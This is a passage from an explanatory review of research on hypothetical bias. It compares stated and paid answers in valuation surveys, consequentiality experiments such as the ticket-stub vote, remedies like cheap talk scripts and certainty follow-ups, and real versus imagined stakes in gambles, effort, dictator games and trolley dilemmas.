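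The results for students are also hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues found a larger bias in student samples, but all their student studies took place in laboratories. When they replaced "student" with "answered in a group setting" in their model, it worked just as well, so they could not tell which of the two mattered. The juicer experiment with a church group shows that adults can take part in a study much like a campus experiment. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for private goods, with a bias about 11% smaller in studies that used only students.

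The reviews also disagree about the effect of asking the same people both the hypothetical and the real question. Murphy and colleagues found a smaller gap in such studies, possibly because participants wanted to appear consistent. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger gap and suggested that asking twice may draw attention to the difference between saying what one would pay and actually paying it.

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers normally study public goods with referendums and private goods with the auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A statistical model then has little basis for separating the effect of the good from that of the method. A few studies can also dominate the data. One study supplied 17 of the 83 estimates in the review by Murphy and colleagues. When they averaged similar estimates within each study, the median factor rose from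 1.35 to 1.50 and the mean from 2.60 to 3.26.

Atozou and colleagues allowed for this with a model that treats estimates from the same study as related, since they share a research team, a recruitment method and other, unrecorded features. Their model fitted the data better than the simpler ones in earlier reviews, and with it they found no reliable effect of using students or of the type of good on its own. The earlier findings on both points therefore look fragile, although failing to find an effect in such a mixed collection of estimates doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

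### Why the reviews rank question formats differently

In Murphy and colleagues' main equation, choice formats cut the calibration factor by about 40%. They thought choices might remind people of alternatives they would otherwise forget. Many marketing researchers hold a similar view and prefer conjoint analysis, in which they work out how much each feature of a product is worth from people's repeated choices between products that differ in price and other features. Schmidt and Bijmolt tested this view and found that conjoint analysis and similar indirect methods exaggerated willingness to pay about 10% more than direct questions did. For an everyday product, they predicted an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect methods.

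The two reviews classify yes-or-no questions at a fixed price differently. Murphy and colleagues grouped them with referendums and conjoint analysis as choice formats, which they compared with open questions and auctions, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt grouped them with open questions as direct formats. In both reviews, the group that included yes-or-no questions performed better, so the reviews contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

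Researchers disagree about whether choice experiments, the wider family that includes this kind of conjoint analysis, reduce the bias. Penn and Hu looked at them separately and found that they did, but Little and colleagues found no reliable difference in a 2012 review. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggested that people may make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it, which makes their preferences look stable without making them accurate. They also suggested that people comparing several products pay more attention to relative prices than to actual amounts.

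The gap may also come partly from how willingness to pay is calculated. Conjoint studies usually let people choose none of the products, and researchers take willingness to pay as the price at which buying the product is as attractive as buying nothing. Suppose a mug is worth 3 points to someone, buying nothing is worth 0, and each dollar she spends takes away half a point. She should then pay up to $6. If she picks "none" less often because the choices are imaginary, and the researcher's estimate for buying nothing falls to −1, her estimated willingness to pay rises to $8, although her view of the mug hasn't changed.

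A handmade finish worth 1 point adds $2 to the buyer's willingness to pay, whether the choice is real or imagined. An imagined choice can therefore exaggerate how much people would spend on a product and still give the right value for one of its features.

### When the result is a trade-off rather than a price

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews nearly 60 articles. Many of the studies found a bias in total willingness to pay, or in how often people chose to buy at all, but not in the rate at which people traded one feature for another. In an experiment by Lusk and Schroeder, for example, imagined choices overstated what people would pay for a product, but the experiment detected no difference in what they would pay for changes to individual features.

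To compare trade-offs fairly, researchers have to allow for differences in how erratically people choose. Suppose a finish has a weight of 0.6 and each dollar has a weight of −0.3, so the finish is worth $2. If another group chooses more erratically, the estimated weights might shrink to 0.4 and −0.2. The finish is still worth $2 to that group, but a researcher who compared only the weights might conclude that they care less about it.

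Health studies often found little bias, environmental studies gave mixed results, and studies of transport and consumer goods usually found substantial bias. The direction of the bias can also differ. In transport, imagined choices tend to give too low a value for saving travel time. Because this value reflects a trade-off between time and money, hypothetical bias can affect trade-offs too.

Imagined choices may be less reliable when they reflect on the person making them. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared real and imagined choices involving a contribution to a wildlife campaign and, in a separate experiment, a voucher. They found a significant bias in the value people placed on the contribution but not on the voucher. They argued that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and that a survey lets them do so for free. However, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does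 the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, found no such exaggeration in another choice with an ethical side. Among the more than 2,100 investors they studied in Germany and France, those making hypothetical choices were not willing to pay significantly more for sustainable investments than those whose choices had financial consequences.

A hypothetical question can also make people seem less responsive to an incentive than they are. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compares real and imagined offers of $0.05 to $1.00 for sharing personal data. More people agreed at higher offers in both cases, but each additional cent had more than six times the effect when the money was real. This is an interactive hypothetical bias, as described earlier. The comparison is imperfect because each real group received one particular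 offer, while the researchers pieced together the imagined responses from people's answers about several amounts.

A uniform overstatement cancels out in AI training. The choice experiments give some reason to hope that imagined comparisons also preserve the relative importance of different features, but the data-sharing experiment shows why developers cannot assume that they do.

### How far to trust the paid answer

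Calibration factors depend as much on the real payments as on the survey answers. This is a particular problem for public goods, which make up about half the studies in the review by Atozou and colleagues. Haghani and colleagues note that in choice experiments on environmental goods, the real payment is almost always a donation. Participants usually donate money that the researchers have given them. Comparing survey answers with these donations may exaggerate the error in the survey, as in the wetland example. It also provides little direct evidence about surveys on compulsory taxes.

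Studies also differ in what they count as real behaviour. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues report that 39 studies compared imagined choices with choices in another experiment that could have consequences. Only seven used the behaviour of people who did not know they were being observed. Because people's true preferences may be impossible to observe, Haghani and colleagues define hypothetical bias as the difference between a hypothetical setting and a more realistic one.

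Even within experiments, the amount people pay depends on the procedure. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the gap was about 20% larger in studies that held practice auctions before the real one. Practice may have lowered the real bids, since it cannot have changed the hypothetical answers of people who took no part in it, but studies with practice rounds could also differ in other ways. In the bitter-drink experiment, the payments people demanded fell from one real auction to the next, so a researcher who stopped after the first round would have reported a different "true" value.

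The strawberry study measured real demand in two ways, and the similar results offer some reassurance. Besides selling at the door, the researchers invited 28 Laramie residents to bid for 15 pints. The 15 highest bids won, and every winner paid the sixteenth-highest bid, which gave people a reason to bid honestly. Over most of the price range, the auction and doorstep values differed by 6% to 13%. These results are close for two such different methods, but the difference is about as large as the gap between real and imagined sales once the researchers left out the unusual team.

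Selective publication could also distort the reviews if journals prefer studies that find a large gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt checked for this by plotting each estimate against its precision. If small studies with unremarkable results had gone unpublished, the plot should have been lopsided, but it was balanced. About a fifth of the estimates they collected came from unpublished work. But their check covers only private goods, and a balanced plot can't show whether researchers chose products or prices that were likely to produce a gap.

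Typical values fall in a fairly narrow range, given how much the reviews disagree about causes. Medians of 1.35 and 1.41, and an average of 1.21 for consumer goods, point to a moderate overstatement in most studies. Dividing hypothetical values by two, as NOAA once proposed, would have overcorrected at least 70% of the estimates that Murphy and colleagues collected and greatly undercorrected the ten largest.

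## Experiments that change whether the answer counts

Most of the experiments behind these averages compare a sale that will certainly happen with one that certainly won't, whereas consequential surveys fall in between. If Carson and Groves are right, a vote with a 20% chance of taking effect should have the same result as a vote that is certain to take effect, and only a vote with no chance may differ. Researchers can test this by keeping the good and the price fixed and changing the chance that the vote takes effect.

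### A vote on a ticket stub

Carson and colleagues ran such a test at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, in April 2001. They reported the figures in their 2004 draft, and Carson, Groves and List published the study in 2014. They invited people entering the show into a side room, paid them $10 each to take part, and asked them to vote on whether to "fund" a small metal box called Mr. Twister. If more than half voted yes, everyone in the room would pay $10 and get a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. Otherwise nobody would pay or get a stub. The group vote turned the collectible into a small public good, which was unfamiliar to nearly all of the more than 400 participants, as only one had seen the stub before.

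For one group, the majority vote was binding. For others, a successful vote took effect only if a ten-sided die landed on certain numbers, such as 1 or 2 for a 20% chance. The 0% group was told that the vote was hypothetical. Each person took part in only one version.

| Chance that a successful vote takes effect | Participants | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
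| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

The four groups with a positive probability show no trend, and chance alone could easily produce the differences between them (p = 0.92). Across the four groups, 45.1% voted yes, compared with 60.3% of the 0% group. If the true shares were equal, a gap that large would arise about 4% of the time. Carson and colleagues took both results as support for the theory.

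The evidence for a jump at zero depends on combining the four other groups. The 0% group's share of yes votes is 12 to 19 points higher than each of theirs, but with so few people, none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from chance. The evidence that other probabilities don't matter is also limited. The true share of yes votes at a 20% probability could plausibly be 15 points higher than in a binding vote, which is about the size of the jump at zero. The experimenter also used different wording with the 0% group, speaking about what people "would" do.

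Votes in the 0% group were also more erratic, after allowing for age, income and whether a participant was a dealer, perhaps because people take less care when nothing depends on their answer. But carelessness alone does not easily explain the rise from 45% to 60%, because random answers would pull the share towards 50%.

Two further versions gave people a reason to vote untruthfully. A successful vote always delivered the stubs, and the die decided only whether people had to pay for them. The stub cost $2 on average with a 20% chance of paying and $8 with an 80% chance. Someone who values it at $5 should therefore vote yes at a 20% chance, even though she would not pay $10 for it. The yes vote was 71.4% at a 20% chance of paying and 58.2% at an 80% chance. The rise from 44.0% in the earlier version to 71.4% in this one, both at a 20% chance, is better evidence that voters respond to incentives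 than the comparison with zero.

An earlier experiment had reached a different conclusion. Cummings and Taylor (1998), in *Does Realism Matter in Contingent Valuation Surveys?*, also varied the chance that a vote would lead to payment, and concluded that the link had to be "rather powerful" before people reported their willingness to pay accurately. Participants in Atlanta voted on paying for booklets warning poor people in New Mexico about an environmental hazard. Carson and colleagues suggest that voters may have expected someone else to pay if they did not, or thought that a yes vote would encourage a fundraising drive. If so, their vote resembled the one with a chance of free stubs, in which yes votes also became more common as the chance of paying fell. This could reconcile the two experiments, but it depends on beliefs that Carson and colleagues did not observe.

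### Trees in Quebec and taxes in Appalachia

Respondents to an ordinary survey aren't told how likely it is that anyone will use their answers, so they have to guess. Vossler and colleagues asked people about that guess in a 2009 field experiment in Quebec City. The 220 participants voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, beside streams or roads, each with a stated cost to them of between C$10 and C$75.

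Three of the four groups could end up paying. In the first, a die picked one of the 12 projects, and that project's chance of going ahead equalled its share of yes votes. In the second, each vote put a coloured poker chip in a bag, and one draw decided the outcome. The third group knew that their votes would help decide which project went ahead, but not how. The fourth group paid nothing. All four heard that policymakers would receive the results.

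The three paying groups, including the one that didn't know the rule, valued the projects similarly. The unpaid group valued them more highly. For a roadside planting 600 metres long and three rows deep, its average value was C$59.63, compared with C$45.05 in the first paying group, a calibration factor of 1.32.

After voting, participants said how far they expected public authorities to take their choices into account. Of the 55 people in the unpaid group, 30 said "moderately" or more, and 25 said "weakly" or less. Without those 25, the unpaid group no longer differed significantly from any of the paying groups. Vossler and colleagues concluded that a survey can get truthful answers if people think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

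However, a sample of 30 could easily miss a moderate gap. The researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, and people who trust the authorities may value trees differently from people who don't. The result also fits the theory poorly, because only one of the 25 doubters answered "not at all". The other 24 reported some influence, which should have been enough under the theory. Perhaps people who tick "very weakly" mean that they have no influence. The result would then fit the theory, but researchers could not use the scale to identify people who think they have none.

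Economists call the prediction of a sharp break at zero the knife-edge hypothesis. Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring consequentiality*, found support for it in a survey of 737 people in the Appalachian region, who voted on one-time taxes to manage stormwater. They defined who found the survey consequential in several ways, using questions such as whether the results would affect policy and whether taxes would rise. Under every definition, willingness to pay was not significantly different from zero among people who did not find the survey consequential. It was positive among those who did, and changed little with stricter definitions.

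The doubters in Appalachia therefore gave low values, while those in Quebec gave high ones. Mohr and colleagues suggest that people may say yes too readily when they don't expect to pay, and no too readily when they don't expect the survey to affect policy. Nobody paid in the Appalachian survey, so it can't show whether the people who believed in it answered truthfully. Their preferences may also have partly shaped their belief, if people who wanted the plan were more inclined to think the county would listen.

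### When giving the answer has a value of its own

A moral choice may matter to the person making it even if it has no consequences. In the laboratory part of *Social preferences or sacred values?* (Chen and Schonger, 2022), 71 people decided how much of a sum of money to give to an aid organisation and sealed their decisions in envelopes. A public random draw determined whether the experimenters opened an envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unread. The chance of opening was either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16, and each participant knew in advance which applied.

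People gave an average of 25% of the money when their decision had a high chance of taking effect and 38% when the chance was low. The difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level in the main regression. An online version with 902 participants and five probabilities gave clearer evidence. Gifts rose from 18% when the decision was certain to take effect to 27% when the chance was one in 100. However, the experimenters could see every decision in the online version, including those they did not carry out.

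The theory predicts no such change, because in the lake example lowering p, the chance that an answer tips the decision, never changed which answer was better. Chen and Schonger prove this more generally for people who care only about consequences, even if they don't maximise expected utility, as long as they avoid any gamble that gives a worse chance of reaching every level of outcome. People who always put duty first would not change their decisions either, because their duty does not depend on the odds. Only people who trade duty off against consequences should respond to p.

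Suppose, then, that saying yes to the lake is worth an amount g to a respondent, whatever the town does. The earlier formula gains a term:

gain from answering yes rather than no = p × (U₁ − U₀) + g

The neighbour who values the lake at $30 would lose $10 if his yes tipped the decision and he had to pay the $40 tax. If g is $3, his gain from saying yes is 3 − 10p:

| Chance that the answer tips the decision | Gain from answering yes | Best answer |
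|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$2.00 | No |
| 0.1 | +$2.00 | Yes |
| 0.01 | +$2.90 | Yes |
| 0 | +$3.00 | Yes |

His best answer changes at p = 0.3 and stays the same from there down to zero. If people differ in g, the share voting yes rises gradually as p falls. In a city where p is one in 10,000, the neighbour would say yes for any g above a tenth of a cent. The survey would be consequential by the economists' definition, but his best answer would be the same as in a purely hypothetical one.

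The ticket stub results fit this argument. Few people feel a duty to vote for a ticket stub, so g may have been only a few cents, too little to change many votes at a 20% chance but enough to decide them at zero. The knife-edge would then appear only when people get very little from the answer itself. Surveys about oil spills and endangered animals ask about things that many people feel they ought to support, so they are probably more like the aid donation than the stub.

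Chen and Schonger considered other explanations for the larger gifts. People might aim to give the charity a certain amount on average, and so promise more when the promise is less likely to take effect. But in some versions of the experiment, the charity got the whole sum if the experimenters shredded the envelope. People with such a target should then have given less as the chance of opening fell, but participants still gave more. Participants might also have stopped thinking about decisions that were unlikely to count, but they did not spend noticeably less time on them.

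The effect can reverse when other people are watching. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim ran a similar experiment with the recipients in the room, and people gave more when their choices were more likely to take effect. The recipients could not tell whether a small gift was a person's own choice or the result of the draw, so stingy people had an excuse when their choices were unlikely to take effect.

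If the chance that a choice will count affects moral decisions, some of the paid answers used as a benchmark are suspect too. Experimenters often ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, and Chen and Schonger warn that this may make people look more generous than they are. In the first paying group in Quebec, each vote had only a one-in-12 chance of being selected. If people felt they ought to support tree planting, the paid values may also have been too high, and the 32% gap would understate the error in the survey.

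### Warnings, second questions, scripts and oaths

Researchers often can't attach real payments to a survey, so they have looked for other ways to improve the answers. One is a cheap talk script, which warns respondents before they answer that people often say they would pay more than they really would, and asks them not to do so. Some scripts are a couple of sentences long and others are nearly 400 words. In an experiment published in 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found that hypothetical votes after a long script were statistically indistinguishable from votes with real payments.

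Certainty follow-up adjusts answers after respondents give them. Respondents who say yes rate how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts unsure yes answers as no. Patricia Champ and colleagues used the strictest version, counting only people who were completely certain, in a 1997 study of donations to remove roads near the Grand Canyon. More people said they would donate than did so when they had the chance, but the strict count closed the gap.

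Researchers use a consequentiality script to tell people that policymakers will see the results, or that they will have to pay if the policy goes ahead. In a 2005 study by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which Mohr and colleagues describe, people who read such a script gave lower values than people who answered a plain hypothetical question. But Mohr and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kabaya in which scripts emphasizing the survey's influence on policy increased support, while scripts emphasizing having to pay reduced it.

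The fourth remedy is an oath to answer truthfully, which participants take before the questions begin. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues tested this with auctions in a 2013 paper. In some auctions, the experimenters assigned each bidder a value for the item, so they knew what an honest bid would be, and the oath brought bids closer to it. In others, people bid to help protect dolphins, and the oath lowered the highest bids but also led some people to bid a positive amount instead of zero.

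*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), an Ohio State University article about Penn and Hu's 2018 review, gives average effects for three of the remedies. The last column of the table applies them to a good that people say they would pay $20 for but actually pay $10 for, close to the twofold gap that the article reports.

| Remedy | Reported cut in the gap | $20 becomes |
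|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 41% | $15.90 |
| Certainty follow-up | 99% | $10.10 |
| Consequentiality script | 95% | $10.50 |

The percentages are Crane's. In their review's abstract, Penn and Hu report only that all three remedies significantly reduce the bias. The oath is not one of the three, so it has no comparable figure.

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that a cheap talk script lowers stated values by about 20%. The 41% in the table is instead the share of the gap between stated and actual payments that the script closes. If people say $20 and pay $10, the two figures nearly agree, since a 20% cut lowers the answer to $16 and closing 41% of the gap lowers it to $15.90. If people say $13.50 and pay $10, the 20% cut lowers the answer to $10.80, but closing 41% of the gap lowers it only to about $12.07.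 Neither percentage can hold for every good. Penn and Hu found that cheap talk works better where the bias is larger, for public goods, and when researchers remind people of their budgets or of other things they could buy.

The 99% figure for certainty follow-up needs more caution, because studies that corrected too little and studies that corrected too much can average out to almost no bias. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that the method adjusts answers more effectively than cheap talk, and that it can remove the bias completely or even overcorrect. Their explanations for why it works better in some studies depend on leaving out eight outliers. When they put these back, none of the explanatory factors was statistically significant.

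### How the cutoff decides the result

Suppose 100 people hear about a water filter at $20, and 60 say they would buy it. Twenty of them rate their certainty at 10 out of 10, eight at 9, ten at 8, nine at 7, and the other 13 at 6 or below. In a real sale to a similar group, 38 people buy the filter.

| Lowest certainty that counts as yes | Yes answers | Ratio to real sales |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 60 | 1.58 |
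| 7 | 47 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 28 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.53 |

A cutoff of 8 matches the real sale exactly, while a cutoff of 7 overstates demand by 24% and a cutoff of 9 understates it by 26%. The same answers can therefore show that people exaggerate, that they are accurate or that they are too modest, depending on which cutoff the researcher chooses afterwards. If only 28 people had bought the filter, the best cutoff would have been 9.

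Researchers can find the right cutoff once they have run the real sale, but by then they no longer need the survey to predict its result. If they have only the survey, they must borrow a cutoff from another study and hope that people use the scale the same way for filters as for whatever that study was about. A developer who discarded unsure raters' verdicts would face the same problem.

Recoding also changes only unsure yes answers and leaves unsure no answers as they are. In the earlier example, where one person in five answered at random, 82% said yes at a low price that 90% would really pay. Changing any of those yes answers to no would move the estimate further from 90%.

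### Lower answers and more truthful answers

The main objection to these remedies is that researchers judge them by whether they bring survey answers down to the paid ones, which can happen without making anyone more truthful. In the filter example, perhaps only 30 of the 38 people above the cutoff would really buy, along with eight of the 62 counted as no. The total is then right, but the researcher misclassifies 16 people. That may not matter to a firm that only wants to know how many filters to stock at $20, but it would mislead a government that wants to know which households value clean water.

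Paid answers may also be the wrong benchmark for survey answers, especially when the payments are donations. Carson and colleagues' reasoning implies that the donations in Champ's study understate what the project was worth to people. In the earlier wetland example, the wetland was worth $30, the survey average was $45 and the average donation was $10. A remedy that lowered the survey average to $10 would match the donations exactly but increase the error from $15 to $20. Penn and Hu acknowledge in their 2023 review that real payments may not reflect actual demand.

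The objection applies particularly to cheap talk because people learn from it which way to adjust their answers. Someone who would honestly have answered $10 may say $8 after hearing that most people exaggerate.

Defenders of cheap talk can point to Penn and Hu's finding that the script lowers answers more where the bias is larger. A script that pushed all answers down should do so whether or not people had been exaggerating, so the finding is some evidence that the warning corrects a real error. But it may also reflect chance. If one group happens to give unusually high answers, its measured bias will be large, and a second group that hears the script will probably give lower answers even if the script does nothing.

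The oath experiment is a better reply because the oath raised some bids and lowered others, and because the auctions with assigned values let researchers judge honesty without relying on what anyone paid for dolphins. Researchers could test the other remedies in the same way, including in cases where people tend to understate their values. A remedy that makes people more truthful should raise their answers in those cases.

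Poe and Vossler defend consequential surveys on different grounds. They reject the distinction between real and hypothetical answers, and would judge a survey by whether respondents have a reason to tell the truth. Researchers don't need to compare answers with real payments to decide how strong to make a script that convinces people their answers count. But the script has to describe the policy and its cost accurately, since Kabaya's results suggest that stressing one or the other can move answers up or down. It also has to be true, so researchers can't honestly use it when nobody will act on the results.

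## Choices about risk, time, effort, generosity and harm

In surveys about prices, people usually say they would pay more than they actually do. The direction of the error is harder to predict for other kinds of choice. Someone imagining a gamble might take more risk than she would with her own money, or less. Experimenters have compared real and imagined stakes for gambles, delayed payments, puzzles, work, gifts and moral dilemmas, and the size of the gap between real and imagined choices varies a great deal across them.

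### Gambles and delays

In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury published what became a standard test of risk attitudes. Participants choose ten times between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. At a 40% chance, the safe lottery pays $1.76 on average and the risky one $1.60. At 50%, the averages are $1.80 and about $1.98. Someone who cares only about the average therefore picks the safe lottery four times and then switches, and someone who picks it more often is risk-averse.

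Gneezy reports in *Experimental methods* that about two-thirds of participants were risk-averse even at these small prizes. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90. People became significantly more cautious as the prizes grew when the money was real, but larger prizes made little difference when it was imagined. At 90 times the original prizes, the worst result is $9 with the risky lottery and $144 with the safe one, and people seem to take that difference more seriously when they might really go home with $9.

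Later studies found that paid and unpaid participants behaved alike. Fitzgerald describes a 2021 study in which Pablo Brañas-Garza and others gave people the Holt and Laury test with and without payment. They concluded from an equivalence test that any difference payment made was small enough to ignore. In 2023 Andreas Hackethal and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of risky choices.

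These results don't contradict Holt and Laury's. The later studies compared how often people chose the safe lottery, whereas Holt and Laury's main result was about how people responded to larger prizes. Paid and unpaid participants could make similar choices when the prize is $2 but different ones when it is $200.

Large imagined prizes may be more informative than small real ones. In a problem Maurice Allais posed in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices come down to whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so someone who maximised expected utility would swap in both cases or in neither. Gneezy reports that in a 2025 study he co-authored, people departed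 further from expected utility as the stakes rose, and choices with imagined high stakes predicted behaviour at real high stakes better than choices with small real stakes did.

This seems to conflict with Holt and Laury's finding that people barely react to larger imagined prizes. The two studies used different problems, so imagined choices may match real ones more closely for some gambles than for others.

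Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider how developers could match AI systems that take risks on a user's behalf to that user's attitudes to risk. They argue that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. The experiments with lotteries support the narrower claim that imagined choices may show fairly well how cautious people are on average with small sums, but miss how much more cautious they become when they could lose a lot.

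Patience seems less sensitive to stakes. In a typical experiment, people choose between amounts such as $100 today and $110 in a year, and someone who finds these two equally attractive has a discount rate of 10% a year. In 2022 Jindrich Matousek, Tomas Havranek and Zuzana Irsova published a meta-analysis of such experiments and found no significant difference in the average discount rate between those with real payments and those with hypothetical ones.

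The comparison shares a weakness that Fitzgerald points out in other meta-analyses, because experimenters decide whether to pay. If economists pay economics students while psychologists leave psychology students unpaid, a difference between the students could hide an effect of the money. But Brañas-Garza and others reached the same conclusion in 2023 from experiments in the laboratory, in the field and online. They assigned payment at random in the online experiments, so Fitzgerald's objection doesn't apply to those.

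### Puzzles and hard work

Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested whether higher stakes reduce errors in reasoning. They worked in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer some participants more than a month's pay. One task was the cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Other tasks tested whether people ignored background probabilities or failed to think through the consequences of each possible case.

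According to Gneezy's summary of results published in 2023, people took 40% longer to answer when the stakes were very high, but their performance improved slightly or not at all. Extra time may not help when the wrong answer feels right, because people don't know they have anything to correct.

Payment does help people solve some problems. Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing It All Back Home*, gave nine visual puzzles from an intelligence test to a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. They told 2,000 of them that each correct answer could earn $2 and did not mention a bonus to the other 1,000. The group told about the bonus spent 51 seconds longer on the puzzles, an increase of 13%, and solved about half a puzzle more on average.

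Gary Charness and colleagues found in 2010 that modest payments also reduced the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things more likely than one of them alone. David Grether and Charles Plott expected payment to reduce preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other, but when they tested this in 1979, it did not.

Stakes matter more for how hard people work. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, compared real performance pay, imagined performance pay and no mention of performance pay. People worked a little harder for imagined pay than with no mention of it, but much less hard than for real pay, even when the researchers hugely inflated the imagined amount. Raising the fixed fee for taking part increased effort, partly because people then responded more to the imagined reward,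 but real performance pay was far more cost-effective.

These experiments reverse the situation in a price survey. A person who says she would pay $40 for a clean lake only imagines spending the money, so she can be generous for free. A person in these experiments does real work for imagined pay. Both respond to the part of the exchange that is real, so the survey respondent tends to promise too much and the worker tends to do too little.

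### Gifts, lies and competition

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. When the money is imaginary, people can look generous without losing anything, so economists generally expect larger gifts. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested this with 1,195 people in Britain dividing £1. One group made real choices, another knew the researchers would pay one person in ten, and the third made hypothetical choices. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 308 people and £5.

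| Amount to divide | Gift, everyone paid | Gift, one in ten paid | Gift, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | about 42% | about 42% | about 42% |
| £5 | 31.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |

At £5, people gave about ten percentage points less when the money was real. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that £1 was too little to matter, so people treated it much like imaginary money. If so, finding no gap at low stakes is weak evidence that people answer hypothetical questions accurately.

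When the stake was £5, the group with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave as much as the hypothetical group, which is harder to explain. The result resembles Chen and Schonger's finding that people gave more when their decisions were less likely to take effect. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think people may have looked at the expected value, which was only 50 pence.

Hypothetical gifts were less scattered than real ones at both £1 and £5. The researchers had expected more scatter, since people might answer carelessly when nothing was at stake. At £1, equal splits were mostly 6 to 10 percentage points more common in the hypothetical group, depending on how strictly the researchers defined an equal split and which comparison group they used. Gifts of the whole amount were 2 to 3 points less common. An equal split is the obvious fair answer, so people may settle on it without considering what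 they would really do.

Some participants may not have realised that the money was imaginary. In a further experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues described an unpaid £5 game to 299 new participants in one of three ways. Before participants decided how much to give, the researchers asked them how likely it was that anyone would receive real money.

| Description of the game | Average estimated chance of real payment | Share certain of no payment | Average gift |
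|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" the situation | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | under 30% | £1.64 |
| The money is "not real" | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

The clearest wording produced the largest gifts, although only the difference from the "hypothetical" wording was statistically significant. Experiments with vague instructions may therefore understate the gap between real and imagined generosity. But the average gift with the "hypothetical" wording had been £2.05 in the main £5 experiment two weeks earlier. Asking people about payment just before they decided may have made them treat the money as real. In that case, the table shows the effects of both the question and the wording.

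People also lie less when there is nothing to gain. Janas and colleagues asked their American participants to think of a number from 1 to 10, showed them a random number and asked whether the two matched. A match paid $20 and anything else paid $10, and nobody could check the answer. If everyone had been honest, about 10% would have reported a match. In the group with real stakes, 31.4% reported one, compared with 18.6% in the hypothetical group. Assuming that nobody concealed a true match, about 21% of the real-stakes group lied, compared with about 9% of the hypothetical group.

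The same participants also chose how to earn money in a counting task. They could take $1 for each correct answer, or compete for $2 each and get nothing unless they beat a randomly chosen opponent. In the hypothetical group, which also appeared more honest, 57.2% chose to compete, compared with 48.1% when the money was real.

### Harming one to spare many

Moral choices about harm are difficult to study with real stakes. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues reported an experiment in which people could keep money by letting someone else receive painful electric shocks. People were more willing to accept the other person's pain when the choice was real than when they imagined it. When the researchers described the imagined situation in more detail, the answers came closer to what people really did.

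Dries Bostyn and colleagues adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In their 2018 experiment, participants could press a button to give one mouse an electric shock, or do nothing and let five mice receive it. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button. Among people who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would.

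In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. FeldmanHall's participants did so for their own gain, while Bostyn's did so to reduce the total harm, so the results don't show that real stakes simply make people less moral.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) reports that attempts to recreate the trolley problem with mice had mixed results, and he puts money on the tracks instead. His 301 participants decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, while their own bonus was safe. Dickinson divided the sample in half by scores for traits such as narcissism and sadism. Six of the dilemmas had at least one bonus on each track and more on one than the other. In the higher-scoring half, 90% always saved the greater number of bonuses, compared with 83% in the other half.

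The same people had answered ordinary trolley questions about imagined deaths four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen to save the greater number were 13 percentage points more likely to do so again with real money. So imagined answers contain some information about how individuals will behave.

But this doesn't show that people do what they say. If real stakes had made everyone 20 points more likely to pull the lever, the earlier answers could still have predicted who was most likely to pull it. Dickinson also had no group that answered the money dilemmas hypothetically, so any difference between the two sets of answers could be due to the change from deaths to dollars or to the years in between.

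### Whether researchers should pay for choices

Economists and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether participants need real incentives. The journal *Experimental Economics* considers only studies that provide them, while many psychologists think participants take a task seriously without being paid for their answers.

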